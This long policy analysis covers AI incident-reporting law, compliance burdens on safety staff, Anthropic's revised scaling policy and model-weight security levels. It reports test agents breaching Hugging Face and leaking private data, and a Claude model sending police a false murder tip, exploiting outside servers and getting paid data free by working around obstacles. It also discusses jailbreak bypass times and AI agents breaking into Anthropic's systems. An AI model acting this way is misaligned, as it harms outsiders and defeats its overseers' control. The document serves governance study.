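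Anthropic discovered this and similar incidents in late September, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as cited in Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published a report on 9 October. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never passed to investigators. Other incidents in the report were closer to hacking. For example, models exploited flaws in outside servers, and in two cases they obtained paid data for free. Anderson's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

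Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a serious restriction for a company whose products have to work on the live internet. It came more than two months after the July breaches showed that a test can affect outsiders.

### What the law required

No AI law in force in the United States required either company to prevent these incidents, except to the extent that the company had committed to doing so in its own framework. It is less clear whether the law required a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm to people or property. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic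 risk.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply these conditions to the Hugging Face breach and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may simply have used every means they could find. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so any deception was arguably unprovoked. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" for loss of control, which makes it easier to argue that the last condition was met. A developer still has to settle all three questions before it knows whether to file a report, even though the report is meant to help others answer them. Even a compulsory report could consist of little more than a date and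 a short summary.

European law goes further, requiring a provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the breach. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026), that breach was reportable, but future incidents may not be. The reporting duty already existed in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

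| Rule | Did it require prevention? | Report of the Hugging Face breach | Report of the false police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's framework promised | Arguably not required | Almost certainly not required |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, but perhaps not during testing | Probably required | Doubtful, since the harm was slight and outside the EU |
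| Federal AI arrangements | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The false tip falls well outside California's definition. It hurt nobody and was not an attempt to escape Anthropic's control. The model may also be below the law's compute threshold, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models.

Even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped the Philadelphia police much. The 72 hours begin only once a developer has reason to believe there was an incident, and Anthropic noticed nothing for about ten weeks. At both companies, the long delay came before detection. A duty to monitor internal tests would have shortened it, but none of the American laws imposes one.

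### Does the AI Act reach a model under test?

The Commission now has to decide whether its own law covers these cases. On 29 August it sent its first requests for information, including a set on safety and security to developers of some of the most advanced models. In October it sent requests about the breaches to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, and about outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. A company that gives an incorrect or misleading answer risks a fine, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office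 can run its own evaluation of the model.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and was preparing formal proceedings that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales.

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, interprets this as covering the time before any deployment, even inside the company. On a plain reading, the exemption covers the model that drove the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Four members of the European Parliament, including the act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, complain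 that current rules leave Europeans unprotected during research and testing.

The Commission disagrees, though its officials explain its position differently. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Another official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

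Article 2(8) makes it hard for the Commission to act when an unreleased model escapes, because it exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market, and an escape doesn't count as placing it there. The Commission has a stronger case when the model was already on sale. This was true of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents also took part in the attack on Hugging Face and copied private data into a public dataset. It was also true of Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been available for months when it wrote to the police. The exemption arguably doesn't cover testing a model after its release, although the Commission would still have to show that the company had neglected a severe risk.

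The exempt period can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. If a court rejects the Commission's reading, developers will have no European safety duties during this period, when their models are often more capable and less restricted than anything on sale. If the court accepts it, the threat of a fine will give developers a reason to contain their tests, but the duty may begin only after containment has failed.

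### What would have happened anyway?

Developers changed their behaviour considerably in 2026, but the timing suggests that law directly caused little of the change. OpenAI announced stricter controls that slowed its research on 21 July, before the Commission could fine anyone. Anthropic's review of its records came nine days later and cites OpenAI's disclosure. Alarm and concern for reputation explain both steps better than legal duty does. Pressure from customers probably mattered less, since the breach affected neither OpenAI's products nor its customers' data.

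The government sometimes pressed AI companies without a statute to back it. After Anthropic's October report, an FTC spokesman wrote that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional", though no federal law generally required it. Anthropic had discovered an incident in late September. It told the Philadelphia police three days after President Trump created his AI task force, and told the task force on 9 October. The task force's creation may have led Anthropic to report sooner, but the dates are also consistent with the company needing two weeks to investigate.

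Legal rules have most clearly helped regulators get information from developers. When the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily didn't contain enough information, the AI Office could demand more, and both companies replied. Regnier cites such replies as proof that the rules work, but he declined to give details, so outsiders can't tell whether they have made any model safer. The office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few.

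The prospect of new laws may also have influenced developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists bills that followed the Hugging Face breach. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and another bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, though they had presumably drafted both earlier. The sponsors of a September bill on rogue agents cited the breach. A company that expects such bills has a reason to tighten its controls before Congress requires it to. That incentive may explain some controls that would otherwise be called voluntary or credited to SB 53.

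### Why few catastrophes prove little

The absence of a catastrophe caused by an AI model, both before and since the current rules took effect, is weak evidence for or against them. With three developers and a made-up risk of 2% per developer per year, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 94% if the rules do nothing and 97% if they halve the risk. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely at the start of the year should, after a year without a catastrophe, put the chance that the rules work at 50.8%. It would take about 36 such years to raise that to 75%.

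Serious incidents don't prove that the rules failed, either. If a rule prevented half of all escapes, the other half would still happen and be reported. Models also became much more capable in the months when the rules took effect, which could have led to more incidents even if the rules helped.

Smaller incidents, such as the 44 that METR documented, are more informative because there are more of them. But counting them can mislead, because the count can rise when developers catch more misbehaviour, even if less occurs. Suppose a developer's agents misbehave 100 times a year, and the developer catches and reports 10 cases. If a law halves the misbehaviour and raises the share caught to 40%, the developer will report 20 cases.

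A better measure is who finds an incident and how quickly. In July a victim detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the false tip. If rules are improving developers' control over their own systems, developers should start finding such cases first, within hours or days. That improvement would be visible long before any change in the number of catastrophes.

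## When does compliance use up safety effort?

Even rules that change little can take up safety staff's time. A developer that must test a model, write up the results and answer a regulator's questions will usually give this work to its safety staff, since few others can do it. They then have less time for whatever they had judged most urgent.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest account of the problem from inside a frontier developer. Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP was voluntary, so his evidence concerns promises that no regulator enforced. He is also an interested party, because his wife has a position at Anthropic and he had pushed for the rewrite for a year.

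Karnofsky thinks that a measure requiring a lot of work for a modest gain in safety pulls safety staff away from their top priorities. In his view, people who find the measure unreasonable work hard to meet its literal requirements but neglect its purpose. Resentment then spreads to safety measures in general, which makes the next one harder to introduce. He also found that harsh consequences tempt a company to understate risk.

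### What the policy achieved at Anthropic

Under the old RSP, Anthropic had to have a set of protections called ASL-3 in place once it could no longer rule out that a model would help novices make certain weapons of mass destruction. These protections included resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of jailbreak resistance without something very similar to the RSP.

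Much of the gain was organisational. Researchers built filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Other teams had to fit the filters into the live product, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies that also offer Claude to use the filters. Most of these people had other priorities. The RSP made the goal official, and a senior officer tracked progress across departments.

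Even writing a report to justify its claim that it met ASL-3 helped Anthropic, because gathering the information showed staff where the biggest weaknesses still were. Since then, colleagues have told people who want to loosen a filter that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Still, Karnofsky says he is "pretty uncertain" that the jailbreak goal deserved all the energy it got, and he calls the policy's effect on security mixed.

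Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts the gain was large. In the comments on Karnofsky's account, he estimated that a person could jailbreak any model on a given question in about ten hours, a tiny fraction of the time a weapons project takes. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that example said a later bypass on biology took about 40 hours and was fixed after they reported it. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong. Forty hours would not stop a determined group, although repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice.

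### When an honest finding is expensive

The policy's next levels worked much less well. They implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once a model crossed a higher threshold for weapons capabilities or for speeding up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would do so within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirement did not take effect soon.

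Risk assessment also suffered. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a capability threshold, it would have to slow down or stop while its rivals continued. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he would be unlikely to say so publicly if it had.

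Such pressure can influence a company's findings most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this unclear, the finding is a matter of judgement, and a company facing a ruinous consequence has a strong reason to judge in its own favour.

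Karnofsky concludes that a public target helps when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that working toward it remains a better use of people's time than the alternatives. Jailbreak resistance was ambitious and turned out to be achievable, though he is unsure whether it was robustly beneficial. Protection against states within two years was not achievable. Anthropic had set its targets by working out what would make the risk low, without first asking whether anyone could reach them. Under the new RSP, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals that it can miss without having to stop.

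### Too strict, or badly aimed?

Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept much of this reasoning. They say it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it will not honour. But they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because reporting a high risk and defending the release anyway will cause less alarm than breaking a promise to stop. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

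Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that several had weakened theirs by July, but that doesn't show that they were following Anthropic.

Habryka draws a different lesson. He had told Anthropic employees for years that no company could meet the target for security against state-backed attackers while staying competitive, and he says they dismissed him. If the failure was that easy to foresee, Anthropic needed better advice before it chose the target, and the episode is weaker evidence against binding targets in general. Karnofsky concedes part of this, saying he had assumed companies would push back on goals they could not reach.

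Habryka says there was also a huge waste of effort outside the companies. He guesses that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and money went into plans built on commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". Karnofsky replied that work on testing models began before those commitments and has other uses.

### Which lessons apply to a law

Anthropic was under pressure to understate risk partly because it was acting alone. If a law bound every rival, an honest finding would do a company much less harm, because the company could stop without losing its place. The law could also give every company enough time to meet a hard target. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

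A law brings this benefit only if the consequence applies to every competitor. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, each assesses its own, and crossing a threshold means a six-month halt. If only the company that reports a crossing has to halt, it has the same reason to keep quiet as Anthropic had. If one report halts all three, the company that reports loses some sales but keeps its position relative to the others. A company that had fallen behind might then report a crossing too eagerly, so somebody other than the competitors should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

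Karnofsky's other worries apply at least as strongly to a law. The threat of a fine will pull staff off other work faster than a voluntary policy does, and it also encourages companies to comply with only the letter of the law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that high compliance costs and heavy penalties together make "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion, attractive. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework. There may be good administrative reasons for this, but it lets the company keep its boldest promises out of the document that exposes it to fines.

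Rigidity is a bigger problem in a law than in a company policy, because changing a law requires a legislature to act. Karnofsky needed a year to change a policy that Anthropic was free to rewrite. Detailed lists of safeguards therefore belong in a law only where experts already know what works. For more capable models, Karnofsky would have governments require developers to make the case that their risks are low, much as drug companies must for medicines, and let them choose the method.

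Karnofsky also observes that a law requiring what developers already do is much easier to pass than one requiring something new. Such a law is unlikely to provoke a backlash or use up much effort, but its benefit must come from companies that do not yet follow the practice. Karnofsky expects a company with little interest in safety to ignore a voluntary policy and abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. A company cannot abandon a law so easily, so the case for legal requirements is strongest for companies with little interest in safety, which are quite unlike the safety-minded developer he describes.

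### The same rule at two companies

A made-up example shows how much the result depends on the company. Suppose a rule takes twenty people's full-time work, and this work is worth 40% as much for safety as the best thing they could do instead. One unit is one person doing the most useful safety work available.

Suppose compliance takes 20 people, who together contribute 8 units to safety, while each person doing other safety work contributes one unit. If a careful developer with 100 safety staff hires nobody, it must move 20 of them to compliance, and its total falls from 100 units to 88. It must hire 12 more people to get back to 100. A careless developer with five safety staff hires 15 more to comply. All 20 do compliance work, and its total rises from 5 units to 8.

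| Developer | Safety staff before | New hires | Units before | Units after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, hires nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 | 88 |
| Careful, hires enough to break even | 100 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Careful, compliance work worth 80% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| In between, hires the minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Careless, hires the minimum | 5 | 15 | 5 | 8 |

If the careful developer hires nobody, the two developers' combined safety effort falls from 105 units to 96, so the rule wastes effort if we simply add up the units. But an extra unit probably reduces risk more at a developer that has few. If risk reduction grows with the square root of effort, the careful developer loses 6% of its risk reduction and the careless one gains 26%. That could be worthwhile where the outcome depends on the most careless company. The example assumes that the careless developer does the work as well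 as the careful one, which is optimistic.

Real safety teams seem to differ even more in size. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarizes a rough count from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which found that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full-time on safety. OpenAI has about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The count does not define safety work, so the figures are imprecise, but a better definition would probably still show a wide gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh.

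### What compliance costs

Complying with the current American laws probably takes far fewer than twenty people. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the original RAISE bill, which he opposed. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. At 2,000 hours a year per full-time employee, the highest estimate equals 1.4 employees. That is less than 1% of a team of 200, but almost half of a team of three.

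These numbers are guesses by language models. The bill that Rinehart examined required regular outside audits and applied to companies based on what they spent on computing. The amended law dropped the spending test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Official estimates are not much more reliable. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on powerful models, which it expected to take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought the rule would cover at most 15 companies, which would mean 333 hours each if all 15 were covered, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Industry groups called the total far too low, and three language models estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company. When congressional auditors reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018,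 they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, calculated that a strict draft of the AI Act would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the investment in a model. Its figures imply a cost of about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, on an investment of roughly €2 billion. But almost all of the €2 billion pays for hardware, so compliance could take a lot of staff time and still add only a small percentage.

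The work of compliance is more usefully compared with the size of the safety team. The Future Society assumed that internal testing of such a model would take five extra people a little over five months, or about 2.2 years of one person's work. That equals 2% of a year's work for a team of 100, and 44% for a team of five. Two of the five extra people would be specialists in attacking models, whom a company cannot hire immediately even if it has the money.

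Critics of the AI Act often cite much larger figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both mention costs of up to €400,000, or up to 17% of the cost of a system. The two figures match only for a system that costs about €2.4 million, and a frontier model costs hundreds of times as much. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's code of practice gives no figure and says only that the work deserves a "significant investment of time and resources".

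Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what a frontier developer spends on compliance. Regulators could get one by asking each company how many hours its safety staff spent on a rule and what work they postponed to comply. The burden could change as rules accumulate. Nuclear power is the usual cautionary example. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that extra quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel.

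### Could AI do the paperwork?

O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, both expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap. It could test other models, search them for weaknesses, watch for incidents, draft reports and track changes in the law. But it could not guard a data centre, replace the human testers that some methods need, or shorten a waiting period set by law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that companies will have little choice but to automate compliance, because checking fast-changing systems by hand would cost too much.

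In the staffing example, suppose AI cuts the people needed from twenty to five and the work is still worth 8 units. The careful developer then has 103 units, so a rule that used to reduce its total by 12 units now adds 3. But Anthropic's staff learned from their ASL-3 report because they had to gather the evidence and think about it. If a model writes the report and nobody at the company learns from it, the developer loses the 8 units and its total is 95. Automation is therefore most useful for tasks whose value lies in the result, such as repeating a test on every new version of a model, and less useful where people benefit from doing the work themselves.

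O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. Their sample law would fine people who export a model's weights without permission if the model greatly helps novices engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only after an official found an automated test that wrongly flags or wrongly clears no more than 1% of models and costs at most $10,000 per model.

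They admit that the dangerous ability might arrive before the automated test does. That is a serious weakness in this example, because current tests of biological risk rely heavily on human experts and may be among the last to be automated. A malicious developer could also use the automated test to guide the training of a more dangerous model. Triggers make more sense for reporting duties, where a late start does less harm. But the reporting duties in current American laws appear to take few hours at a large company, so waiting would save little time.

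### An objection to every rule

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, responds to people who support rules on catastrophic risk in principle but oppose each bill as vague or burdensome. He argues that these objections would defeat any law, because every law has some vague terms, every regulator has limited resources, and every fixed cost is harder on small firms. He notes that SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training, and let them choose their own precautions. In his view, a critic should describe a better law and give a reason to think that Congress will pass it.

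That is a good answer to complaints about burden in general. It is less effective against the argument about safety staff, which has to make claims that can be checked about how many people a rule takes, what else they would have done, and whether the company will replace them. Rinehart's best objections to the RAISE bill are similarly specific. He asked, for instance, why a developer whose model had passed an independent audit should also have to show that releasing it was reasonable. A legislator can answer such a question by removing one of the duties, or by explaining what each would catch that the other would miss.

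### Requiring the effort itself

A law could also keep its paperwork from displacing safety work by setting a minimum for that work. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff, or a minimum investment, for the goals in its roadmap. In the staffing example, if a rule made the careful developer keep 100 people on other safety work, the developer would have to hire twenty for compliance, and its total would rise to 108.

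Other proposals would reserve a share of computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Any increase for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking computing power from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers also have to wait longer for better models.

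Whether a developer loses less by taking computing from customers or from capability research depends mainly on the share customers would get once the rush to build more capable models is over. In Gan's main case, the developer loses less by taking it from customers if that share would be more than 63.5%. A developer that already puts more than 64% of its computing into capability research loses less by taking it from that research, whatever share customers would get later. One leading company may be in this position, since its 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to something other than paying customers.

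The possible gain is large if safety research works as the model assumes. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period. The 75% is an assumption, so the result shows only how much the extra research might matter.

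A minimum share for safety is hard to check. Regulators can measure how much computing a company has, but they would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some work is both. A company under pressure could meet the minimum by relabelling existing projects. Headcounts have the same weakness, as the loose definition behind Olson's figures suggests. A minimum would therefore add safety effort only if someone with access to the company could check how it used its staff and computing.

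## Can several competing developers keep their models from being stolen?

Information security also takes up safety effort, and a developer that spends heavily on it protects only its own models. A thief who wants a frontier model can choose among several companies and will probably pick the one that is easiest to steal from.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker a system at each level can probably stop. It interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier developers, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee. The table gives the resources behind a single attack, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restate them.

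| Level | Attacker | Resources for one attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, security staff always on call |
| SL3 | Criminal gang, industrial spies or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, sweeps for hidden devices |
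| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied without gaps. From SL3 upwards, a company has to assume the attacker is already inside or knows of flaws nobody else has found. At SL4, it can no longer trust ordinary software and hardware at critical points. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy.

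Limiting the rate of outgoing data works because model weights are so large. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the storage system, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it would achieve little and seriously obstruct legitimate work.

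The experts generally agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. A few believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers its lists of measures as a benchmark for security teams to adapt, so a company could implement every SL4 measure and still be vulnerable to the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

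### Research secrets are harder to protect

Weights are one large file that can stay on guarded servers, while research secrets are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable secrets fit into a few sentences, so a limit on outgoing data does not protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five-level scale to secrets and counted 44 ways to steal them. The experts they consulted judged several of these feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees.

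The main defence is to divide research into compartments, so that each person learns only what their work requires. This requires little change at the lower security levels. The top two levels would change how a company works, with limits on travel and social media, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if they have the chips and engineers to use it.

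### Where developers stand

The level each company has reached is not public, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, could only give a personal estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already use the measures at the lower levels.

According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the company's ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably meets the easier version, which doesn't cover such employees. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including senior researchers, so by his account Anthropic was probably between SL2 and SL3 in February 2026.

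RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5, the top security level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Later work has not overturned that judgement. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for that level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the leading developers. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

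The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip designs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, can keep a model's data hidden from the rest of the computer, but they depend on a separate processor for this, and commercial chipmakers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. If nobody can secure those links, training one model across several sites may be infeasible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the top level.

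Public reports of theft are a poor guide to how well current defences work. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. But many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What a voluntary security goal achieved at Anthropic

Anthropic made a concerted effort to reach the ASL-3 security standard under its old RSP. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting the company to build up its security capacity faster, give more attention to protecting weights, and put much more work into controlling outgoing data. He considers the first change good and the other two mixed. He thinks limiting outgoing data was "a pretty good bet", but that the focus on weights may have drawn effort away from the "unsexy" side of security, the many small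 repairs that help against every kind of intruder.

The February 2026 rewrite also changed who is supposed to reach SL4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at that level for the whole industry once models can either significantly help expert teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons or fit two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises to reach SL4 on its own, because if it paused to do so, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It plans instead to maintain its ASL-3 protections, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and fund ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April.

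Even the industry-wide recommendation may be a level too low. Thiergart and colleagues treat a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for SL5. For roughly the same ability, Anthropic recommends SL4, although it wants the defences to hold against "top-tier states". By RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most of these states' standard operations, of which each state can run more than 100 a year. It does not stop the few operations they care about most, and a model that can do AI research by itself would be an obvious target for one of those.

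### Two breaches in the autumn of 2026

In early October, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems while taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days and failed, then its AI agents got in within 12 hours through business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's advanced models, according to Inc. Russia. The agents did not reach source code or model weights.

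The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the danger and broke the programme's rules. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. It sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it gains from making the breach look alarming. But Alex Stamos, who heads security at the AI company Cognition and studied the findings, also called them serious and said Anthropic could have handled its outside software better.

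The breach fits Karnofsky's worry that ordinary security is neglected. The agents got in through routine office software, where they found conversations about research. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reports that an Anthropic developer had resigned publicly in September, saying the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work on tools like Slack.

It is less clear that the agents outperformed the human researchers, because the humans attacked Anthropic's own software, while the agents went through other companies' products. Still, a firm a few months old needed less than a day of automated work. RAND's scale rates attackers by their people, time and money. If AI makes each attack cheaper, defences built to stop a $1 million operation will stop fewer attackers every year, and a developer will have to keep improving its defences to stay at the same level.

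The other case involved an insider. On 30 September, an OpenAI team that searches for surveillance equipment found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested an engineer who had joined the company's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI says that he planned to plant more devices, but that it has seen no sign he took weights, source code or customer data. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings.

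RAND's SL3 measures include regular sweeps for hidden devices. A sweep found this device, but only after it had been in place for a few days. The room had no security camera when somebody installed the device. As at Anthropic, the information at risk was what people say to each other, which securing the weights would not protect.

### Why competition weakens security and also rewards it

Security measures at SL4 and above slow research, and RAND expects them to reduce productivity and convenience far more than measures at lower levels do. A developer that adopts them alone loses ground to its rivals.

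Competition also leads staff to move between developers. An engineer who joins a rival still remembers the training method, and each move adds to the number of people a spy could approach. Thiergart and colleagues propose restricting what staff with the most sensitive access may do after they leave. If only one company imposed these restrictions, it would find it harder to recruit.

A developer also bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose losing its weights would cost a developer $10 billion in business and everyone else $90 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of theft from 5% to 3% is then worth $200 million to the developer and $2 billion to society. If the measure costs $500 million, the developer has no financial reason to buy it, although the benefit to society would be four times the price.

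In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) therefore want public money for protections that no single company can justify commercially. They also argue that states pose threats that no developer can handle alone. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the advice. They disclose this, and the reasoning about shared harm doesn't depend on who makes it.

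An older case shows how a company can judge the seriousness of a theft by its own losses. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details about the design of its technology. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check until the story came out more than a year later.

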